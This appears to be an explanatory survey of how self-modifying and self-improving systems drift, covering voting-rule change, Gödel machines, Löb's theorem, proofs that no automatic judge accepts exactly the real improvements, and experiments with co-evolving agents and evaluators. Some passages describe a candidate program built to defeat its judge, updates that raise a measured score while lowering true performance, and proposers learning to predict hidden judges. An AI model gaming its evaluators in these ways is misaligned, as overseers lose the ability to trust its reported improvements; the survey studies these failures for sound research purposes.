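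A tie-breaking rule that makes indifferent voters keep the present rule would prevent this. Any two voters disagree half the time, and then only one of them can be satisfied, so no rule can satisfy both more than three quarters of the time. Majority rule would therefore survive. A voter 2 who looked ahead would also refuse the first step, which is why Gafni extends his model to forward-looking voters.

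### A separate rule for amendments

Many constitutions use one quota for ordinary decisions and another for changing that quota. Barberà and Jackson show that a constitution with simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the quota is self-stable in every society. This is because there is always a voter who opposes raising the quota above a majority and one who opposes lowering it below a majority.

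A voting rule can be replaced even when amendments require a two-thirds majority. In a group of five cautious voters and eleven eager ones, the eager voters want a quota below simple majority, and they can adopt it because eleven out of sixteen is more than two thirds.

A rule has little protection if the rule for amending it is weaker. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, less than either threshold.

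A separate amendment rule also leaves open who may change that rule. Barberà and Jackson hold it fixed in their model, so it anchors the system. Gafni adds that control over budgets, appointments and emergencies can leave such a higher rule formally in force but ineffective.

### Small steps defeat foresight

The elite in the monarchy example faces a large jump. Foresight offers much less protection when change can come in arbitrarily small steps, as Gieczewski (2021) shows in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*. In his model, people join or leave an organisation depending on its policy, and the current members choose the next policy.

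He gives the example of a town with a tax rate of 20 per cent, whose median voter wants 18. A rate of 18 would attract people whose median voter wants about 16, and so on down to 10 per cent, where the median voter it attracts wants no change. Suppose the median voter always wants to move the rate a fifth of the way from its current level to 10, and each voter's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rate and the one they prefer.

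If the town can change its rate only in steps of two points, short-sighted voters lower it from 20 to 18, then 16, then 14. They stop there because the median voter at 14 wants 13.2, which is closer to 14 than to 12. Patient voters stop at 18. The median voter at 18 wants 16.4 and so prefers 16 to 18, but foresees that moving to 16 would lead to 14, which is farther from 16.4 than 18 is.

If the town can choose any rate, the median voter can lower it by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, for a gain proportional to $\varepsilon$. The change also gives control to a slightly different median voter, but that person wants almost the same thing, so the resulting loss is typically much smaller than the gain. Gieczewski proves that, under some conditions on preferences, the policy always ends up at a point where even short-sighted members would leave it alone, which is 10 per cent in this town.

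Foresight still slows the fall in the tax. With frequent votes, his formula implies that the gap between the tax and 10 per cent shrinks at a third of the voters' discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the tax takes about 42 years to fall from 20 to 15 per cent, and at 1 per cent it takes about 208 years. Short-sighted voters who vote once a year would make the same cut in a little over three years.

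Acemoglu and his co-authors get permanent stability because they assume a fixed, finite set of states. Gieczewski notes that if voters become more patient while the available steps become smaller, the outcome depends on which change happens faster.

### Parts that gain and lose influence

A self-modifying system resembles these societies if changing a part also changes who approves later changes. Suppose an evaluator must approve each new planner, and a sufficiently capable planner gains the right to approve the next evaluator. An evaluator that considers later changes might reject a better planner to avoid being replaced by a worse evaluator. The rejection would look like a mistake to an engineer who watched only the planner's results.

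In the monarchy example, a possible remedy is to require both groups' consent for any change to constitutional monarchy. The elite could then safely accept reform because it could block democracy, and both groups would be better off than under absolutism. Similarly, a designer who keeps approval rights fixed while the parts improve removes this reason for refusing improvements. However, anyone who holds a veto can also block changes that everyone else needs.

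The guarantees of stability do not carry over so easily, because they depend on fixed preferences. The elite ranks democracy last before and after every reform, but a changed evaluator, like Gandhi after a pill, may welcome changes the old one would have refused. The construction needs a fixed order of states, and that order can change when preferences do, so a state that was stable under the old preferences may not be stable under the new ones. Barberà and Jackson likewise expect a self-stable constitution to last only as long as a society's views have some continuity.

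In *Political Economy in a Changing World*, Egorov, Sonin and Acemoglu allow payoffs and political power to change at random, as long as people and institutions can still be arranged in a suitable order. Their model covers outside shocks, which members can include in their forecasts. But if a system's own changes alter preferences, the new preferences may not fit such an order.

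## What a part can prove about its successor

The stability results for institutions fail when a change alters the preferences of whoever must approve the next one. A designer could respond by requiring proof, before each change, that the change and everything it leads to will be good by the system's present standard. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a program in *Gödel Machines*. If its axioms are true, the program cannot drift, but it must reject every improvement that it cannot prove to be one.

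### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code itself, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

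$$u(\text{switch to the replacement now}) > u(\text{keep the present code}).$$

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even $u$.

Both sides of the inequality cover the whole future. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better replacement the search might find later. The left-hand side includes all the rewrites the replacement will make. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch is globally optimal, in the sense that it beats waiting for an alternative. The same test also applies to changes to the part that makes the changes.

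For a planner, a world model and an evaluator, this rule amounts to a shared score with foresight. The machine would accept a more accurate world model only if the accuracy provably raised the expected utility of the whole system. It could adopt a new utility function only if the switch were provably better by the old one, so in the drift example it would refuse the first reset. (The rule need not last forever. If the machine can prove that its best course is to repeat one rewarding action for the rest of its life, it may delete the proof searcher to save time.)

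Some useful proofs are short. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to show that the gain outweighs the few steps the switch takes, without calculating its expected utility. But the initial search can be extremely slow. It tries all possible proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets a share of $10^{-20}$. If that program needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the search may take about $10^{23}$ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine may install a faster searcher, but it first has to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the change.

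A designer could supply a better searcher from the start, but the axioms would remain a problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about goals in the outside world depend on assumed prior probabilities for what the agent will observe. Even a correlation in the agent's own records counts as evidence only if its memory is reliable. An agent whose proof rests on wrong assumptions can approve a harmful change. Since any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, even a machine with unlimited time may have to pass up real improvements.

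### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot use that assumption in its own proofs. This matters when the successor also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so the design repeats like tiles.

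Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory $T$, that the action achieves its goal. It considers handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$.

1. The agent can prove that the successor will act only if $T$ proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. It cannot predict which action that will be, because the successor is faster and will know more. It therefore cannot check the proof in advance.
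3. It needs a general principle instead: if $T$ proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, $T$ can prove this principle for a given action only if $T$ already proves that this action achieves the goal.
5. To have the principle for every possible action, $T$ would have to prove that all of them achieve the goal, including the disastrous ones.

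The agent can still act on any particular proof it has found, but it cannot establish in advance that proofs it has not seen will have true conclusions.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) states Löb's theorem for ordinary arithmetic. If arithmetic proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", it already proves $\varphi$. Let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. The argument uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$".

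If $\psi$ is provable, then so is $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, and so is $\Box\psi$, because a proof in $T$ can be checked within $T$. Together they make $\varphi$ provable, and $\varphi$ then follows by the assumption. This reasoning can be carried out inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. Since $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, and these two give $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

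An agent can avoid the obstacle by approving only successors that use a weaker theory than its own. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with added axioms saying that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$, where the series ends. Starting from $T_{100}$ allows a hundred successors, but each can prove less than its parent, which is odd for a process meant to improve the agent.

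Other ways around the obstacle have different drawbacks. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three properties: $T$ can combine what it has proved, it can confirm its own proofs, and anything derived in the logic counts as proved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have all three, and become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. For belief, assuming that the agent never believes a contradiction is enough to produce the inconsistency. The paper constructs two logics that avoid this problem. Any such logic must weaken at least one of the three properties, so an agent that uses it cannot make some inferences that look obvious.

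Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs are not subject to Löb's theorem, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for such agents. One is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its responses to all possible situations in one computation and the world reacts only to what it does, not to how it decides. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it has already made all its decisions.

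If an agent decides one situation at a time, it has to trust its later decisions, and the proof then needs another assumption. Suppose the agent must press a green or a red button on two occasions and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red. The matching toy similarly stopped at half the score it could have had. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. The proof assumes that such traps don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption.

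*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps, so it guarantees nothing beyond those steps.

### No judge accepts exactly the improvements

A system can also judge each change with a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer instead of a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic judge that always gives an answer can be right about every possible change.

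The present system is modeled as a program $p$ and the proposed replacement as a program $q$. A program's true score $J$ is 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever. A perfect judge would accept $q$ exactly when $J(q) > J(p)$.

Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, and let $q$ be a program that runs the judge on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$, then outputs 0 if the judge accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

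| Verdict on $q$ | Output of $q$ | True score, from $p$ to $q$ | The judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0 | 0 → 0 | accepts a change that is no improvement |
| reject | 1 | 0 → 1 | rejects an improvement |

The same construction works for any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues show that it is also impossible to build a searcher that returns an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, even if the searcher can read the proposer's code. This task looks easier than judging every candidate, because the searcher only has to find one improvement. In their proof, the proposer lists one new candidate and otherwise only copies of the present program. The candidate runs the searcher, then fails if the searcher picks it and succeeds otherwise. The searcher therefore either picks a failure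 or misses the only improvement.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a judge flips coins and is wrong about any given change with probability at most one third. An ordinary program could simulate every sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the change if that probability is at least one half. This program would judge every change correctly without randomness, and no such program can exist.

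Moser and colleagues also cover systems in which only one part changes while the others stay fixed. They treat the whole system as a single program, and their proof applies if one version of the part makes the system fail and another makes it succeed. Adding a second judge to check the first raises the same problem for the second. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that if every supervisor in a hierarchy can modify itself in ways that may disturb the property it is meant to check, no general procedure can determine, at any level, whether the supervisor's verdicts will stay correct.

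It is less clear how much this matters for actual systems. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about judges is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. They add the explicit candidate that exploits the judge, the result about search, and conditions under which guarantees become possible again. Schmidhuber had already discussed Rice's theorem and considered its infinite range of cases irrelevant to a machine that encounters a limited number of events while it runs.

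A judge that fails on some possible program may still be right about every program that an actual proposer writes. The proposer needs the judge's code to write $q$, so hiding the code protects against this attack, although $q$ still exists. The protection weakens if the proposer sees past verdicts or reviewers' comments, because it can learn to predict the judge from them. The theorems also don't apply to a judge that consults a person.

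A judge can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, but then it misses every good one. The Gödel machine is a more useful version of this cautious judge. If its proof system is sound, it accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many. A program can go through all proofs and list every change that the machine can prove to be an improvement. But no program can list all real improvements, because confirming that $p$ has a score of 0 may require confirming that it runs forever. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the list of provable ones, and the list would then contain every real improvement.

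### Guarantees within a time limit

Guarantees are possible again if the judge limits how long it tests each program, how many proposals it considers and how long the proposer may spend on each one. Let $J_T$ be the bounded score, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The judge tests the proposals in turn and takes the first that scores higher than the present program. This procedure always ends and selects only changes that raise $J_T$. If the proposer delivers all its proposals in time, the judge also finds an improvement whenever there is one among them. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the judge can compute them in advance.

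The self-defeating candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the entire search, which includes testing a candidate for up to $T$ steps. It therefore cannot finish within $T$ steps, and its bounded score is 0.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that practical systems built on language models already use tests in place of proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) show how to cap the probability of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the measured objective. This guarantee applies only to the measured score, and the true score may change differently.

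### Accepted updates that make the system worse

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which raises the bounded score and lowers the true score. In an example with ten tasks and a time limit of $T$ steps per task, the true score is the number of tasks that a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within the limit. The initial program solves all ten, but idles for $T+1$ steps before each answer. Each update makes the program solve one task within the limit and stop solving another.

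| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A judge that applies the bounded score perfectly accepts all five updates. It cannot detect the losses, because late and wrong answers both score zero. The example involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the judge. Unlike in the earlier examples of drift, the standard stays the same here, but it differs from the true objective.

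The judge allows this decline but does not require it. It would also accept a program that speeds up one task and still solves the other nine late, so whether the true score falls depends on what the proposer generates. If dropping hard tasks is easier for the proposer than speeding them up, its proposals would have the steady bias that drift requires.

In this example the damage is also limited. A program that solves a task within the time limit also solves it eventually, so the true score can't be lower than the bounded one. The gap between them is at most ten, and each harmful update narrows it by at least two, so at most five can occur in a row. Real benchmarks don't guarantee such a minimum, because a program may pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a case in which the scores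 used to accept updates rose while correctness by an external measure fell.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the time limit short for routine updates and retesting occasionally with a longer one. If the longer limit is long enough for the idle steps, version 0 scores 10 and version 5 scores 5, so a designer who kept the original program for comparison would discover the loss. A proposer could still produce the same decline under the longer limit by making the slow answers slower. It is still unknown how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the retest schedule.

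## Agents and evaluators that improve each other

Some systems built on language models let the judge improve along with the parts it judges. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced an early example, the self-rewarding language model, in 2024. The same model answers prompts, grades its own answers, and learns from the grades. Training therefore changes the judge too, and if the judge favours a certain style, the next answers will have more of it. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour outputs like their own, and that training under a learned judge tends to stop helping within a few rounds.

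The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses a fixed evaluator. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system archives the variants and ranks them by their benchmark results. These tests replace the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. A later version, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates a variant by the pooled success of all its descendants, because a variant's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform.

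A fixed evaluator can stop giving useful scores. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) paired an agent that writes scientific papers with a reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its score could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

### Replacing the judge at checkpoints

Their own system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version in its archive is a workspace that contains task agents, evaluators and a "meta-agent" that edits the code of all of them. For example, a workspace may hold a paper writer and a paper reviewer. The writer has no benchmark, but the reviewer's benchmark, the anchor, is a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions.

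The search runs in epochs:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which grades every writer until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents produce new workspaces, which contain new writers and new reviewers.
3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. The highest score wins, and the current reviewer wins ties.
4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every record that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers themselves, and the new reviewer grades them again when the search returns to them.

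Erasing old grades matters because they would otherwise outweigh the new reviewer's grades. In a control run that kept the old grades, the rankings of agents before and after a reviewer was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so a new reviewer hardly changed the direction of the search.

The score in step 3 is a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the accuracies that are plausible given the results so far. A reviewer that has judged 10 papers and got 9 right scores about 0.64, while one that has judged 100 and got 85 right scores about 0.78.

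Checkpoints come at doubling intervals, which limits regrading to twice the budget of 12,288 evaluations. A checkpoint after every evaluation could require about 75 million regradings. The doubling intervals also make the reviewer change much more slowly than the writers, which resembles the separate learning speeds used in adversarial training.

### Coders, writers and reviewers

Iacob and colleagues compared their Red Queen system with HGM-H, a version of the Huxley-Gödel search that keeps its evaluators fixed. Both searches ran on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks, and started from the same agent, built on GPT-6 Astra. Of the 28 tasks that neither search had seen, the Red Queen coder passed 23 (82.1 per cent) and the HGM-H coder passed 21 (75.0 per cent), a difference of only two tasks. The difference shrank to one task when both coders ran at high reasoning effort.

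The evolved code reviewer may have contributed little to this lead. The search produced its best coder after three replacements, and every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, almost the same share as of the patches that passed. Shared code could explain the lead instead. In this run, 83 per cent of the accepted code edits changed code that both roles used, so work on the reviewer could have improved the coder directly.

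The final reviewer distinguished good patches from bad ones. Among patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19 per cent of the failing ones, while its predecessors accepted 85 per cent. But it also accepted only 47 per cent of the passing ones, while its predecessors accepted 89 per cent.

The results for writers are more convincing. Each writer produced 100 papers, which a panel of four automated reviewers accepted at the following rates.

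| Writer | Sakana reviewer | DGM-H reviewer | HGM-H reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| Red Queen, five times the cost | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

Three of the reviewers came from other systems and also preferred the Red Queen writers, so these writers had not merely learned to score well with their own judge. However, no human expert graded the papers, and the reviewers disagree so widely that their average score is a poor measure of the papers' quality.

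The HGM-H reviewer also accepted generated papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To counter this bias, the Red Queen system collects generated papers that replaced reviewers had accepted and gives later candidate reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of the human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the best Red Queen reviewer without this incentive and 88 per cent for the HGM-H reviewer. Nobody knows how many of the generated papers deserved acceptance, so similar acceptance rates do not prove that the new reviewer is fair.

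In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7. The HGM-H agent averaged 3.73 and a hand-built system averaged 4.07, all with standard errors of about 0.4. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the Red Queen agent, the hand-built system led 4.08 to 4.03.

### How losses add up over ten replacements

Every replacement relies on estimated scores, which can be wrong. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s exact score on the anchor and $b(e)$ its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than $\eta$. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so

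$$Q(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{new}) - \eta \ge b(\text{old}) - \eta \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

A replacement therefore lowers the exact score by at most twice the measurement error. The full drop occurs when the estimate is too high by $\eta$ for the challenger and too low by $\eta$ for the incumbent. If $\eta$ is 0.02, the exact score can fall from 0.90 to 0.86.

If the system remeasures all candidates at each checkpoint, unfavorable measurement errors can recur. Ten replacements can then lower the score by up to $20\eta$, from 0.90 to 0.50. This worst case requires the system to overrate every new evaluator when it wins and underrate it at the next checkpoint.

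If the estimates carry over unchanged, these losses cannot accumulate. Each winner's estimate is at least as high as the previous winner's, so the last is at least as high as the first, and the total loss over any number of replacements is at most $2\eta$. The Red Queen system is in between, because it keeps its anchor records through every replacement but continues to add to them.

If scores are exact and come from a fixed anchor of $N$ equally weighted items, every replacement raises the score by at least $1/N$. So there can be at most $N$ replacements, and a displaced evaluator can never return, as in any finite system with a shared score. This guarantee covers only the items in the anchor. If a reviewer is right on 84 of 100 papers, the estimate of its accuracy on papers in general has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

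The criterion itself changes when the system adds credit for rejecting generated papers. A reviewer's score is then

$$Q_P(e) = \tfrac12 p_+(e) + \tfrac14 p_-(e) + \tfrac14 r_P(e),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its accuracies on the anchor's good and bad papers, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool $P$ of generated papers that it rejects. The pool changes at every replacement. If the change can shift any reviewer's score by at most $\delta$, then the new reviewer's score under the new criterion is at least the old reviewer's score under the old criterion, minus $2\eta + \delta$. Over ten replacements the permitted loss is $20\eta + 10\delta$. Even with perfect measurement, a $\delta$ of 0.05 allows a fall of 0.5.

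The two unchanging terms make up three quarters of the weight, but they do not guarantee a minimum level of performance. A challenger that rejects the whole pool can beat an incumbent that accepts all of it, even if the challenger scores almost 0.25 lower on the labelled papers. With a new pool, the score on the labelled papers can drop again in the same way.

In the DeepSWE run, the system replaced its code reviewer eleven times but used only eight different reviewers, so four of the replacements brought back an earlier one. A changed pool or a revised estimate could explain these returns. The current reviewer's score on labelled patches still rose from 0.03 to 0.48 over the run, so the system was not simply cycling.

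Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would let the evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to what it can measure. In a blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues add that their early searches were short and that they had not yet tested at scale whether the benefit builds up over many generations of stricter evaluators.

### Judges outside the loop

A system can also pass an accurate test on familiar data while getting worse on all other data. Huang and colleagues measured this in robot and driving policies, the programs that choose a machine's movements. In each generation, a loop collects experience, retrains the policy, and uses its own judge to decide whether to keep the result. They added a sealed judge, whose data, parameters and schedule are hidden from the loop.

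The difference between the gain the loop reports and the gain the sealed judge measures is the sum of judge error and a transfer gap. Judge error is the error in the loop's measurement of the gain on its own data. The transfer gap is the difference between the true gain on that data and the gain under new conditions. If the loop reports a gain of 0.05, but the policy truly gains 0.02 on the loop's data and loses 0.03 under new conditions, the judge error is 0.03 and the transfer gap is 0.05. A better judge of the same data can remove only the judge error.

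The researchers use the sealed judge to compare the old and new policies on the same hidden conditions, one pair of runs at a time. They accept the new policy once a confidence interval for its average advantage lies entirely above zero, and otherwise keep the old one. If the conditions are drawn independently, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5 per cent per generation, which means at most 0.5 wrong verdicts on average over ten generations.

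In a simulation where a robot arm places objects in a basket, the problem was errors by the judge, a classifier that decided which attempts had succeeded and was retrained on its own labels. In one generation, it accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts as successes because the arm was holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looked like success. The loop still did not collapse. When Huang and colleagues retested the final policies, success rates had risen by 0.21 where the classifier had made the decisions and by 0.18 where the sealed judge had. On new starting positions, the gains were 0.02 and 0.06, respectively.

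In simulated driving, the transfer gap caused most of the harm. In one set of runs, policies' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.05 on the loop's own test frames but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, a city absent from their training data. Scores also fell by 0.038 to 0.064 on unseen drives in the training cities, so the new city accounts for only part of the drop in Boston. A judge that made no errors on the loop's own frames would still have kept 8 of these 15 policies.

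Huang and colleagues also tested whether the sealed judge accepts real gains. On pairs of driving policies with known true differences, it accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. They also built a driving loop that did improve. Its score in the unseen city rose from 0.638 to 0.649 when its own learned critic decided which changes to accept, and to 0.674 when the sealed judge decided. Using exact scores on the loop's own frames instead raised it to 0.689, because in this loop the gains transferred and the sealed test left many small gains undecided.

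Replacing the classifier with a stronger off-the-shelf judge was not enough. The largest vision-language model tested accepted only 3 per cent of the misleading failures, but it also rejected 31 per cent of true successes.

These loops ran for five to eight generations, all in simulation. The one physical test compared two published versions of a driving policy on a full-size van. The version with further training got farther into a curve in all six blind pairs, by 10.4 metres on average, but a safety driver had to stop both versions every time.

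### One set of weights for two jobs

The Red Queen system can freeze its evaluators because they are separate enough, but a self-rewarding model cannot freeze its judge while the rest of the model learns. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied a single set of weights that has to learn both to write code and to judge it. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters.

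In the baseline, the model wrote programs and learned from how many unit tests they passed. In the other condition, the same adapter also learned to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones. After five rounds, the researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the model's output had moved from the original model's.

| | Original model | Tests only | Shared adapter |
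|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Programs that pass on the training problems | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Programs that pass on HumanEval, an unseen benchmark | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The shared adapter had drifted about 34 times as far, although its training penalised drift more heavily. A sixth round raised its pass rate on the training problems to 69.6 per cent, but it still scored below the original model on HumanEval. The programs it trained on became shorter, from an average of 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the sixth. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the very short answers in the comparison task led the adapter to write shorter programs.

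The experiment used one model and one random seed, and the difference on HumanEval amounts to about four problems out of 164. The shared adapter also received more updates than the baseline, so the extra training could explain some of the drift. Unit tests, not the model's own verdicts, supplied the reward in both conditions. The drift therefore came from training one set of weights on several tasks, and a loop that also used the model's verdicts as rewards might drift further.

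### Evaluators that fall behind

Freezing a judge for too long also causes problems. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads a set of answers to the same prompt and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for them. A frozen verifier then checks each answer against the list. As the answers improve, they all meet the old criteria, so the scores no longer show which are better.

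The evaluator therefore earns a reward for criteria that divide the answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is highest when half of them do and zero when all or none do. Swapping all the yes and no judgements leaves this reward unchanged, so a criterion that favours worse answers can earn as much as one that favours better answers. An anchor distinguishes between the two. It is a set of prompts, each with seven answers ranked from best to worst, and the evaluator earns a further reward when its criteria reproduce the ranking.

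The researchers first trained an evaluator on the original model's answers and used it to improve the model. They then compared further training with the same evaluator to further training with one updated on the improved model's answers. The updated evaluator led to larger gains on all four writing benchmarks. Updating the evaluator on the original model's answers instead could make it worse. The experiment covered only two rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, and another language model judged the writing.

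In a separate test, the researchers removed each reward in turn and measured how often the evaluator picked the better answer, averaged over six benchmarks. Accuracy was 58.1 per cent with both rewards, 56.9 per cent without the anchor, and 52.7 per cent without the reward for dividing the answers. All three evaluators learned from the answers of a single unchanging model, so the small drop without the anchor reflects only one update. The test cannot show whether that drop grows when evaluator and model keep changing each other.

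### Judges that prefer in a circle

A system can cycle even if its judge never changes. Many systems use a language model to judge which of two candidates is better, and keep the winner. If the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the winners repeat in a cycle, as in the example with three voters.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for such preferences with answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8 per cent when they were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent in every case. GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, was thus least consistent when the models were similar, as successive versions of a self-improving system usually are.

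These judges are old, but later work reports similar results. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises the research as finding that inconsistent preferences are common and get worse with weaker judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two answers were more accurate but also more often inconsistent. *ELSPR* (2025) cites an attempt to solve the problem with six different prompt templates, which brought only limited improvement.

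Some inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge sees the candidates. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes the common precaution of asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and picking at random if the verdicts disagree. Xu and colleagues also asked in both orders and concluded that position bias causes only part of the inconsistency.

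Averaging over many tasks does more to prevent cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared. A system that selects on a single task is therefore at much greater risk of cycling than one that selects on a large benchmark.

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that in a complete set of pairwise results, any cycle of more than three candidates contains a cycle of three. Checking every group of three is therefore enough to show whether there are any cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's inconsistency by the share of these groups that form a cycle. Ten candidates form 120 groups of three, so a share of 5 per cent would mean six cycles.

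Cycles can also arise without a language model as judge. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models by majority vote among three metrics, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and found that cycles were widespread. The same voting rule can produce drift. In the made-up example below, higher numbers are better, and each version beats the previous one on two of the three metrics.

| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity | Better than the previous version on |
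|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | speed, brevity |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | accuracy, brevity |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | accuracy, speed |

After three approved replacements, the system is worse than version 0 on every criterion. If the scale continues below zero, the same three steps can repeat forever. A judge that compared averages would have rejected every change, because the average of the three numbers falls from 6 to 5, 4 and 3. A judge that kept the original rule but also required each version to beat a stored copy of version 0 would have stopped at version 1.

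Xu and colleagues suggest comparing every candidate with every other and fitting a single strength score to each, so the final ranking cannot contain a cycle. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. A new candidate in a group of 20 needs 19 comparisons, but a tournament that chooses opponents of similar strength reduces this to five. A self-improving system using this method would need to keep old versions as opponents.

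### The goal drift index

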